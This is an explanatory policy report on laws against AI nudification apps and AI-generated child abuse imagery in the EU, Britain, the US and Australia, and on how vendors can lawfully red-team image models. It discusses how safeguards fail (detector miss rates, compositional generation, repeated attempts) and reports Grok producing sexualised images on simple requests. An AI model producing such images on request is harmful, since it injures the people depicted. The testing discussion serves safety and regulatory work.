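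The text does not specify an acceptable failure rate. Suppose a vendor makes 300 realistic attempts to nudify photographs of consenting adults and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the vendor can say with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%. But if users make 100 such attempts a day, a 1% rate would mean one new fake a day, or 365 a year. A regulator could reasonably decide that this is not "sufficiently reduced", and a small developer could reasonably complain that it was never told what rate to meet.

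The European Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban began to apply, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Vendors therefore have to comply before they know how the Commission will finally interpret the rules. But they had just over four months between the regulation's entry into force on 27 July and the start of the ban, which was ample time to test whether their apps digitally undress people on request.

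Open-weight models are the hardest case for the Act. Its recitals let a developer's corrective measures depend on how it released the system, such as through an open-source release. This concession is hard to avoid. Someone who alters such a model and sells access to it becomes a provider and is responsible for the result. But the Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away an altered model on a forum may not be covered.

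### Users, app stores and fines

The ban also covers "deployers", people or organisations that use an AI system, but only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A designer who gets an indecent picture by accident does not break the ban, even if the vendor should have prevented it. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a boy who nudifies a classmate at home is almost certainly not a deployer. He is still subject to criminal and data protection law, as in Almendralejo.

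App stores, search engines and messaging apps usually aren't providers of the tools they carry, so the ban doesn't bind them directly. On 2 December the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risk from nudification apps and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading these apps. These requests for information can lead to a formal investigation but are not accusations of a breach.

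The AI Act caps fines at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The lower cap protects honest start-ups, but it also applies to the many vendors of dedicated tools that are small. A vendor with annual sales of a million euros could be fined at most 70,000 euros. An order to leave the market is a greater threat to such a vendor, if the authority can identify who runs it.

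National authorities enforce most of the ban. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, which would normally include a big vendor's own chatbot. Victims and organisations can complain to either, or go directly to court. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. Belgium has picked a regulator and set money aside, but The Brussels Times found that the Belgian parliament had not scheduled a vote on the necessary law.

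A separate rule requires providers to mark AI-generated pictures in a way that software can read. Newer systems have had to do this since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A mark could help a school or the police prove that a picture is fake. It won't help much against vendors who already ignore the law, and it doesn't prevent the harm to a girl who appears in a fake. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm, or being transparent about it, is "not nearly enough".

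### Britain's new offences

The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudification tool, according to the government's overview of the act, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The offence doesn't include using one, but a pupil who does so falls under the existing laws on indecent images of children.

The act also makes it a crime to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image generator", meaning an AI model optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the images were already illegal but the altered models were not, even though offenders trained some of them on the likeness of one child and sold them at a profit. The Internet Watch Foundation found a single web page with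 links to models of 128 named victims.

This offence poses less risk to careless companies than the European ban does. The factsheet says it "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes the targets as offenders who optimise models for abuse. The nudification offence also seems aimed at people who deliberately build or sell such tools. A company whose ordinary photo editor undresses people because nobody tested it could break EU law without committing either British crime. That may be the right limit for offences that can carry a prison sentence, but it means only regulators can deal with careless vendors.

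Another new offence covers people who run or moderate online services intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. A company that doesn't know what its users are doing is not guilty of it. The act also lets courts order people to delete intimate images, which could help with the copies that pupils keep on their phones, where no platform can reach them.

Platforms will have to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. Unlike the European ban, British law on such images also includes those of a person covered only by underwear.

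British online safety law mostly doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user in private, a gap that the Grok episode exposed. In February 2026 ministers announced that they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to close it. Their plan relied on a power to extend the online safety law through later regulations, so the act itself probably puts no new duty on chatbot makers.

The available sources do not make clear which of these measures are in force. In Britain, an offence often takes effect only when ministers issue a further order, sometimes months after the act becomes law. Neither government summary gives a start date for the two tool offences or the removal duty. The factsheet, published twelve days after the act became law, still describes the altered models as "not currently illegal", though officials may have kept the wording from an earlier version. Shultz, Heumann and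 colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, wrote in October that British rules now require removal within 48 hours. It is still worth reporting a picture at once, because platforms have older duties to deal with illegal content that Ofcom can enforce today.

### The American 48-hour rule

In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's removal service of the same name. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, and treats realistic AI fakes like photographs. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to provide a way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act does not forbid making or selling a nudification tool.

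The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Email and internet access providers are exempt. So are services that mostly choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section. The Act doesn't clearly exempt private messaging, so it is unclear how the duty applies to end-to-end encrypted chats.

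A valid request must come from the person shown or someone authorised to act for her, such as a parent. It needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a statement that she did not consent. A girl who has only heard about a picture can't provide the information needed to find it. The time limit also doesn't suit the way pupils share pictures. Many use stories on Snapchat or Instagram, which normally disappear after 24 hours, so a platform could obey the law and still remove nothing before the story expired. The rule will help much more with pictures that stay online.

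The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Victims can't sue a platform under the Act. Newsroom America reported on 20 May, the day after the duty began, that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency told the public to use a dedicated government website to report any platform that neither removes a picture nor answers within 48 hours (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Local news sites gave similar advice, including the Kansas outlet Hays Post (*FTC*, 2026).

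### Will platforms remove the wrong things?

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the Take It Down Act's removal duty before the Act passed. American copyright law also lets people request removal, but the complainant must swear to part of the claim, and the poster can object and have the material restored. The Take It Down Act has neither protection, and it shields platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Someone could therefore use it against a news photograph or an adult performer's own work. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative supported the Act's new criminal offenses but not the removal duty, because it feared misuse and selective enforcement by the government. Its objection carries some weight because the group campaigns for victims of this kind of abuse.

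The incentives do point towards removal. Suppose a platform would pay a penalty L for leaving up a picture it should have removed, and would lose an amount c by removing a lawful one. If p is the chance that the request is justified, removal is cheaper whenever

p > c / (L + c)

With a penalty of $50,000 and a loss of $50, the threshold is about 0.1%, so a platform that considered only money would remove a picture even if it believed 998 of 1,000 such requests were false. Real platforms are less quick to remove pictures, because the agency won't penalise every mistake and users complain when their posts disappear. But a small site without lawyers may act almost this way.

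For a fake of a schoolgirl, this bias towards removal does more good than harm. A mistaken removal takes down someone's post for a while, but a delay may let the picture reach the rest of her year. The objection is stronger for political and artistic material, which someone may want removed because it is true or embarrassing. Congress could address much of the objection by letting the poster contest a removal, with the picture staying down until someone has reviewed it. It could also penalise people who knowingly send false requests. Neither change would delay the removal of pictures reported honestly.

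### American states go after the tools

Because federal law does not target the toolmakers, states and cities have tried to act against them. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's law on unfair business practices. The suit needed no new statute, but the city had to identify the operators. A California law passed in 2025 also allows lawsuits against businesses that knowingly help such services operate, including payment firms and web hosts that say they merely provide a general service. The law presumes that a business knows if it continues to supply the service for more than 30 days after receiving proper notice.

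Minnesota targeted the technology itself. A bill introduced there in 2025 prohibited anyone who controls a website or app from letting people use it to nudify pictures, with penalties of up to $500,000 per use. The bill became law, and in July 2026 xAI sued in federal court to block it as unconstitutional.

Masnick (2026), who writes about technology and free speech, has no sympathy for xAI but thinks it is right on the law. He calls the statute "ridiculously overbroad" and would rather see people who use such apps shunned. He admits that norms take time to form. Girls who are at school now would have to wait a long time for that protection, and boys who share fakes in a group chat already get approval from the people whose opinion matters to them. But his legal point doesn't depend on whether shunning works. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict a way of making pictures and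 so restrict lawful pictures too.

A narrower law would have better prospects. The European ban is limited to realistic pictures of identifiable people, allows for consent, and exempts vendors with adequate safeguards. American legislators could copy those limits and start with minors, since the Supreme Court left the federal ban on altered sexual pictures of real children in place in 2002. A ban that covers only tools for making such pictures would be easier to defend than one that also covers tools for making an artist's nude of a consenting adult. But it would be harder to enforce, because most tools accept photographs of both children and adults.

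States can also use general consumer law, as Virginia and Oregon are doing against Musk's companies over Grok. It lets a state challenge a company's public claims about its safety, which raises fewer free speech problems.

### Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, acted before any of these tool bans existed. In September 2025 it formally warned a British-based company behind some of the world's most visited nudification services. The services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and people had used them to make fakes of Australian schoolchildren. The regulator relied on a compulsory industry standard that requires online services, including risky AI generators, to take steps against CSAM. Companies that break the standard face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

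That November the regulator announced that the company had cut Australian users off from three of its services. The regulator achieved this within about three months and without a court case. The company remained free to serve people elsewhere, including in Britain, where selling such a tool was not yet a crime. Australians could also get round the block by disguising their location, though the extra step will deter some pupils.

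### One invented app in four places

A hypothetical company in Lisbon has 20 employees and annual sales of four million euros. It sells a photo editor that changes clothes, hairstyles and backgrounds from typed instructions. The editor runs on an image model licensed from a larger company and is available in Portugal, Britain, the United States and Australia. A newspaper reports that schoolboys have used it to undress classmates in photos.

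| Place | What the company would have to show | Who could ask |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | That nudification is not the app's purpose, and that its safeguards reliably prevent it | A national authority or a court |
| Britain | Little about the tool itself, unless prosecutors have evidence that the company made or adapted it for nudification | The police; Ofcom, if users share pictures in the app |
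| United States, federal law | Nothing about the tool, but prompt removal if the app has a public gallery | The FTC |
| Minnesota | That people there can't nudify pictures with the app, if the law survives | The state or a court |
| Australia | That it has assessed the risk of CSAM and taken suitable steps against it | The eSafety Commissioner |

The Portuguese authority would have the most questions. Advertisements and app store descriptions would show what the company meant the editor to do. If others could repeat the newspaper's result, its report would show that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible. The case would then depend on the safeguards, and the company would need dated test results, a record of complaints and proof that it fixed the faults it learned of. It could not simply blame the larger company's model, because it offers the finished app under its own name. The maximum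 fine would be 280,000 euros, or 7% of its sales.

In America, the 48-hour duty very likely applies if the app has a feed where users post their results, but probably doesn't if the app only returns pictures to the person who made them. The company could therefore reduce its federal duties by removing the feed, without changing the image model, while the boys carried on making fakes and sharing them elsewhere. Existing federal law on CSAM would still apply to anyone who knowingly produced it, but it is difficult to prove what a company knew about one picture among millions.

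A company that prepared for the European questions would also have most of what the Australian regulator wants and evidence that could help it in Minnesota, so keeping four separate standards would be foolish. But none of these laws requires the company to hire an outside tester or show its results to anyone before launch, so it may never have to prove anything unless someone complains or a journalist investigates.

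### What enforcement has achieved

The record against dedicated tools is short, and most of it comes from before the new bans.

| Authority and date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco city attorney, 2024–2025 | Operators of 16 nudification websites | Ten sites offline or closed to Californians by June 2025; one operator paid $100,000 |
| Italian data protection authority, October 2025 | One vendor | An order to stop processing Italians' data |
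| Ofcom, November 2025 | One vendor | A fine of £50,000 for lacking age checks |
| eSafety Commissioner, September–November 2025 | One vendor | Three services closed to Australians |
| FTC, May 2026 | A dozen websites | Warning letters about the removal duty |
| European Commission, December 2026 | Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta | Requests for information |

The two payments come to about $165,000. That is less than half of 1% of the $36 million that Lakatos estimated as the trade's turnover, so fines on this scale are a small cost of doing business. Ofcom fined the vendor for failing to keep children away from pornography, not for nudification. In theory, the vendor could have complied by checking its customers' ages and continuing to operate.

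Withdrawals are the better result. San Francisco closed off ten of the 16 sites it targeted, and three services that pupils were known to have used withdrew from Australia. Neither seems to have shrunk the trade as a whole, since visits to the ten leading sites were still rising slightly in late 2025. But worldwide traffic matters less to a school in Sydney than whether local pupils can still find a working tool, and nobody appears to have measured that before and after the services withdrew.

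Search engines can still list a site's pages after it closes. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites linked to sexual deepfakes for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in such material or associated with it. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had since gone offline, in some cases because authorities had seized them. The researchers want search engines to drop all results for seized sites automatically. That would take little effort and would spare victims from finding their names beside a description of a picture that no longer exists. The audit covered only politicians, who are easier to search for than schoolgirls, so it can't show how often this happens to pupils.

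Shultz and colleagues also note that no EU rule sets a fixed deadline for removal, and that the strongest duties fall on the largest platforms while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. A 48-hour rule would not fix the second problem, because operators who ignore the police will also ignore a deadline. They would rather require app stores, payment firms, hosts and sellers of web addresses to check their customers, and hold these companies liable for failing to prevent abuse. The app store tests support this approach, since the stores removed apps within days once someone gave them a list.

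The obvious measure of the American rule is how long platforms take to remove a picture after a valid request. The FTC could publish that figure along with the share of requests that turned out to be false, which would also test the objection about wrongful removal. Neither figure can be learned from warning letters. The European ban is three days old, and the first useful evidence will be whether the apps that researchers found in October are still on sale to a 13-year-old in the spring.

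## How can a tool be tested when the output is illegal to make?

Red teaming an image tool for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is legally risky because a successful test produces an illegal image. In Britain, this is true even if the child is invented, because the law also covers wholly synthetic images.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, sets out what each group may do in the United States.

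| Group | Hold CSAM | Use its hashes | Train software on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosting companies | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only law enforcement may generate the material, but Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or technical skill to assess AI models. NCMEC can store abuse images, but it can't check whether a new model produces them. British companies were in a similar position in November 2025. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that they were "legally blocked" from such testing, or at significant legal risk.

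Because sexual images of minors are illegal to make, developers either test their tools with lawful stand-ins or don't test for such images at all. Few developers discuss the subject publicly. According to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Anthropic said its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain how.

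### What can testers check lawfully?

For schools, the most useful lawful test is to try to nudify photographs of consenting adults. This would very probably have exposed Grok's basic failure. The test works best when the vendor bans nudifying anyone, because an attempt on an adult then tests that rule directly.

The adult test is much less informative about a tool that allows nude pictures of adults, because a girl's protection then depends on the software recognising that she is a child. Testers can't solve this by choosing adult volunteers who look fifteen, because British law treats a computer-made picture as showing a child if that is the main impression it gives.

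Vendors can also disconnect the image generator and test only the filter that reads requests. This can't produce an image, but it also doesn't show what the generator would have produced if the filter had missed a request. On a live tool, even a refused request carries some legal risk, because asking for illegal material may count as attempting to make it. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that American states make this explicit, so that they can prosecute offenders whom a safeguard has stopped. Such a law would increase the legal risk to testers unless it exempted them.

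Testers mostly rely on lawful requests that resemble the forbidden ones. Kale and colleagues warn that these may not reflect how offenders behave. The gap is probably smaller for pupils, who are less likely to have practised evading safeguards. In January, simple requests were enough to get sexualised pictures from Grok.

A vendor can test separately whether its software recognises that someone is under 18 and whether it recognises nudity. The first test needs ordinary photographs of clothed teenagers, used with permission, and the second needs lawful nude pictures of adults. But good separate results don't guarantee that the two checks work well together. Suppose a tool blocks a picture only if both checks raise an alarm. If the age check misses 10% of teenagers and the nudity check misses 5% of nude pictures, and their mistakes are independent, the tool fails in this share of cases:

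1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

The combined failure rate is between 10%, if the two detectors' mistakes overlap as much as possible, and 15%, if they never overlap. The true rate could also lie outside that range, because a vendor generally can't check either detector on real CSAM without help from a reporting hotline or the police. A tool that blocked all nudity would depend only on the nudity detector and fail 5% of the time, however badly it judged age.

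Testers can use a harmless picture to check how a company handles reports. They add the picture's hash to a test list, upload the picture, and see whether the system catches it and how long staff take to act. They can also submit a complaint as a user would. These tests show whether the reporting process works, but not whether staff would recognise a new fake or cope with a hundred complaints on the same day.

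### What can training data show?

Developers can check training data for CSAM by comparing the images with hashes of known material and running a classifier over the rest. They can also avoid collecting images from websites known to host it. The Internet Watch Foundation has a list of more than three million verified hashes and wants developers to check their training data against it, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026).

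Checking a small sample of a tool's training data is not enough. Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 entries of likely CSAM in LAION-5B, a data set used to train many leading image generators, according to *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office. That is about one in every 1.7 million of the set's five billion entries. A developer who examined 100,000 entries at random would have had about a 6% chance of finding at least one.

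Neither hashes nor classifiers catch everything, so some abuse material will probably remain in the training data. Kale and colleagues leave open whether removing 99.9% of it would stop a model from learning to produce more. Removing it is right either way, because every copy is a picture of a real child's abuse.

Even perfectly clean training data would not prove a model safe, because models can combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues showed this with harmless pictures, training image models on blond people and on people wearing glasses, but never on blond people wearing glasses. Given enough training data, the models could generate the combination. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev, Abdalla and colleagues, 2025) used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Its models could still generate children wearing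 glasses after filtering had removed 94% of the pictures of children.

Glasses are a small addition to a face, so neither experiment shows how realistically a model would combine the illegal elements. But both are good evidence against assuming that a model can't produce something just because its training data contained no examples.

Removing pictures of children from the training data is even less useful against nudification. The child's face comes from the uploaded photograph, so the tool may not need to have learned what children look like. Removing adult pornography should help more, because the tool has to base the invented body on something. However, anyone can retrain an open-weight model on pornography. A small vendor that licenses another company's model may have no access to the training data and would have to rely on that company's description of it.

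Kale and colleagues suggest two ways to examine a model without producing a finished picture. Researchers could study its internal calculations for signs that it can combine childhood with nudity, or stop generation early and assess the incomplete result. They describe the first method as unexplored for CSAM. The second raises a legal question, because somebody would have to decide when a partly formed picture becomes illegal.

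### What does a clean result prove?

A vendor with 300 clean tests can be fairly confident only that its tool fails less than 1% of the time. More tests lower that limit but never bring it to zero. If a tool fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly reject a failure rate p only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability of n clean tests to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 3,000 failures across 10 million similar uses.

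| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 10 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. They also apply only to uses that resemble the tests, so if every test was an attempt to undress someone, they cover only such attempts. If one use in a thousand is such an attempt, 10 million uses would include 10,000 attempts, and the same test result would put the upper limit at about three failures. Vendors should therefore report how often people try to misuse the tool as well as how often it fails.

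Tests are also less independent than they look. A vendor that tries 100 photographs 100 times each has run 10,000 tests. But if the result depends almost entirely on the photograph, the vendor has learned little more than it would from testing each photograph once, and the plausible failure rate is nearer 3% than 0.03%.

A low failure rate gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 3% chance of success. The chance may be higher because people learn from refusals. Limiting repeated attempts could protect children even if the vendor can't improve the model further.

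The formula doesn't apply to expert red teaming, because experts look for the attempts most likely to work, so their results are not a sample of ordinary use. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that human experts can find new weaknesses that automated testing misses. A good audit needs experts to find the weaknesses and large automated tests to estimate how often they matter.

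The Tech Coalition, an industry group, also warns against judging a tool by the number of failures alone. It gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. A rising count may mean only that the company tested more or got better at finding faults. The argument is correct, though the group's members have an interest in making it because it helps them explain away bad numbers. Companies should publish the number and kind of tests alongside the failures, and a company that withholds those details shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

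### Britain's testing defence

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the Secretary of State to create a defence for authorised people who make illegal material while testing whether technology can produce it. The defence can cover offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images. Testers should rarely need it for intimate images of adults, because they can find volunteers.

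The UK government expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test AI models, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, says this will be "a small number of organisations" in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The government explains that authorised testers could also possess models that offenders have optimised for abuse, which the act otherwise makes a crime. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences to that offence.

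The act leaves nearly all the conditions to later regulations. These can set rules for testers, charge them fees, let ministers suspend or withdraw permission, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the individual authorisations. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes choosing a tester as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". That is reasonable for technical details, but the public should at least be able to see a list of the organisations allowed to make this material.

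In November 2025, Hanson promised the Lords "rigorous oversight" and compulsory safeguards, according to *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Parallel Parliament's republished record of the debate. A group of experts was to help design protections for data and testers.

The power to make the regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have used it yet. Testers have no protection under the regulations until ministers make them, so a British company that generated CSAM in a test today would probably run the same legal risk as before the act.

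### Should testing be compulsory?

The defence would allow companies to test but would not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC said that testing "cannot be optional" if it is to make a real difference for children (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, 2025). The Internet Watch Foundation wants an AI bill that would make testing a condition of selling a system. The foundation stands to become one of the testers, but its argument doesn't depend on who does the testing. If testing is optional, companies that already take the risk seriously will apply for permission, but careless companies can skip it.

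In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed a compulsory version, calling the government's measure "permission, not obligation". Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have required online services to assess how likely people were to use them to create CSAM. A company that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, or to the National Crime Agency if Ofcom didn't regulate the company. It would then have had 14 days to agree on a remedy. The maximum penalty would have been £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

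Hanson replied that the amendment duplicated existing regulation and could create legal uncertainty. He preferred to bring chatbots under the online safety law. Kidron answered that officials had told her that change would not cover image models more generally. She expected to lose the vote, and the government's factsheet on the finished act does not list the duty the amendment proposed.

Kidron had found a real gap, because a company could still launch an image tool without assessing this risk. But her amendment applied to any "online service", and almost every capable image model carries some risk, so the two-day rule might have sent Ofcom more reports than it could handle. The amendment also required companies to assess the risk but not to test for it, so a company could have complied by producing a document.

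The Internet Watch Foundation's proposal has the opposite problem. It would require tests to "ensure" that nobody can adapt a system to generate CSAM. No number of tests can ensure that, and people can retrain almost any open-weight image model. Taken literally, the rule could keep such models off the market. Some people would accept that result, but Parliament should debate it openly instead of introducing it through a testing requirement.

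A narrower duty could begin with tests that are already lawful. The law could require any company that sells a tool for editing photographs of people to try to nudify photographs of consenting adults with it, run a set number and variety of these tests, and report the results to a regulator. The tests would need no permission to make CSAM, and small developers could afford them. The few authorised organisations could then concentrate on questions that lawful tests can't settle, such as whether a tool that allows adult nudity reliably recognises teenagers.

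### The American proposals

Even a company that wants to make its model safer takes a legal risk by testing whether it can produce CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argues that Congress should create a safe harbour for companies that do this testing. She told Mithani that red teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they are trying to stop face no such limits.

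David Rust-Smith, who works on machine learning at Thorn, said his team would do more red teaming if the legal limits were clearer. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the team has to wait for feedback from partners with permission to review the material, which slows the work.

Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but testers there could still be prosecuted under federal law, which a state can't waive. OpenAI cites a count of 45 states that had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. A federal safe harbour might leave testers exposed to prosecution in those states unless Congress also overrode state law.

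The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a policy against prosecuting responsible testers. In 2022 it published a similar policy for good-faith security researchers, who had feared charges under computer crime law. But a later administration could withdraw the policy, and state prosecutors would not have to follow it. Private agreements with individual companies would be hard to extend to everyone who needs one.

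The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on finding known CSAM in training data. Companies that followed the guidance would get limited protection from liability if their automated collection had picked up such material by accident. As introduced, the bill would also fund research on detection. It would remove an incentive for companies to leave their data unchecked so that they never have to admit what is there. But it would not protect a tester who deliberately made a model produce an illegal picture.

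In a broader proposal from April 2026, OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith work on detection, reporting, research and red teaming, and asks federal policymakers for clear protection for tests that involve images. The proposal would exclude negligent, reckless or "unlawful" conduct. Legislators would have to draft the exclusion for "unlawful" conduct carefully, because making the image is itself unlawful without the protection.

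OpenAI would benefit from this protection, and its proposal doesn't require companies to use outside testers or publish their results. Legislators could ask for both in return. That might also answer an objection Pfefferkorn has heard in Washington, where some people see a safe harbour as a favour to big technology companies they think deserve punishment.

The British and American proposals differ most in when a tester is judged legitimate. Britain would approve organisations before they begin, while a good-faith rule could leave prosecutors and courts to judge them afterwards. A good-faith rule is faster and easier for independent researchers to use, but it also lets an offender claim to have been testing. Advance approval seems better for tests that deliberately produce CSAM. A good-faith rule makes more sense when a lawful test accidentally produces an illegal image, which the Tech Coalition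 warns can happen.

### What could go wrong?

An offender might pose as a safety researcher to get legal protection. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting protection to a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude most impostors but not someone who set up a company for the purpose. Approving each organisation in advance would better guard against that. An offender could still be among the approved staff under either method, so testers should work in pairs, on machines that log everything and have no internet connection.

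The British memorandum provides for a fine if an authorised tester breaks the conditions. A fine may be enough for poor record-keeping, but it would be far too lenient for a tester who took pictures home. The regulations should make clear that such a tester loses the defence and is subject to the ordinary criminal law.

Testing can also harm the testers. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure to this material. Software can sort and blur the results first, but a person still has to check some of them to know whether the software is right. Testers can limit their exposure by stopping at the first confirmed failure, which is enough to show that a tool is unsafe. If a tool fails one time in five, finding the first failure takes five attempts on average. A tool that passes exposes testers to none of this material. Estimating a bad tool's exact failure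 rate would require many more images, which is seldom justified before the vendor has tried to fix it.

Storage may be the hardest practical problem. American companies must report CSAM to NCMEC even if it came from their own tests, and federal law now requires them to keep reported material for a year. A company that tested heavily could build up a collection that would do great harm if it leaked. Deleting the pictures quickly would reduce that danger, but it would leave an outside auditor with less evidence to check the company's account against. One compromise, which would require a change in American law, is to delete the picture but keep the test settings under strict protection, so that an authorised tester could reproduce the result if someone disputed it.

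Reports from testing also take up the time of people who are looking for real victims. The Tech Coalition has created a standard form for telling NCMEC that a picture came from a test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. Separate totals for test reports would help the public too, since Amazon's reports about its training data have already made one year's figures easy to misread.

No safe harbour should allow testers to use photographs of real children to generate CSAM. A sexual fake made in a laboratory still depicts the child, and her parents' consent would not make it acceptable. Testers can use computer-generated faces, after checking that the faces don't closely resemble anyone in the training data. The results may differ slightly from those with real faces, but that loss of accuracy is worth accepting.

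## What should an audit cover beyond the model, and whom would it miss?

An image model can pass its safety tests and still end up in an app that lets a boy make fake nude images of a classmate. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, Jiao, Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They conclude that most of these incidents had causes outside the model, so testing models cannot be enough. Their data support the conclusion about testing better than the claim about causes.

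### The 1,331 incidents

The incidents come from three public databases: 1,143 from the OECD's AI incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They range from fake nudes to a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Coders labelled each incident with one type of harm to the child, one type of harm to society and one "failure mode", the cause closest to the harm.

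The harm to the child was sexual in 447 incidents, a third of the total. The coders classed 316 as sexualisation, which covers making or altering sexual depictions of minors, and 131 as sexual exploitation, which covers distributing or selling them. The most common failure, in 138 of the 447, was a "contextual norms violation", meaning someone used or released a system in a way that broke expectations about age, supervision or consent. Malicious use was next with 100 incidents, followed by failure to comply with rules or regulations with 78.

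Jiao and colleagues infer that controls on misuse would miss most of the 447 incidents, but that doesn't follow, because each incident has only one failure code. They coded the Almendralejo case as malicious use, but nudifying a classmate also violates norms about consent, so they could easily have put a similar case in the larger group, even though a control on misuse might have prevented it.

The coders also often disagreed. To measure this, two of them coded the same 150 incidents separately, and the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

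α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the two coders (alpha) was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failures. Researchers usually want 0.80 for firm conclusions and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones. Given the mix of failure codes, the coders would disagree about 82% of the time by chance, so an alpha of 0.67 means they disagreed on roughly 27% of incidents. They had particular trouble telling broken norms from broken rules, the largest and third-largest groups among the 447 incidents, so the order of the three largest groups is uncertain.

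Only 196 of the 1,331 incidents in the study (15%) count as model failures. That share understates how many incidents a better model could prevent. When an image editor undresses a girl in a photo on request, it does what the user asked, so a coder classifying the incident would probably record it as misuse, even though a model trained to refuse would have stopped it. The study supports extending audits beyond the model, but it doesn't justify auditing the model less.

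A third of the incidents is also not necessarily a third of the harm, because the databases rely mainly on news, court and regulatory reports in English, which favour sudden and shocking events. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot rarely makes the news. Many incidents can also involve the same product, the databases may record the same event twice, and they include no child's own account. The 447 cases combine school incidents with cases of adults making CSAM, so they can't show what usually goes wrong in schools.

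### The girl who never used the tool

The girls in Almendralejo never opened the app that boys used on photographs of them, so they had no account, had accepted no terms and had no settings to change. Jiao and colleagues' main argument about such cases is that controls based on who the user is cannot protect someone who is only in the picture.

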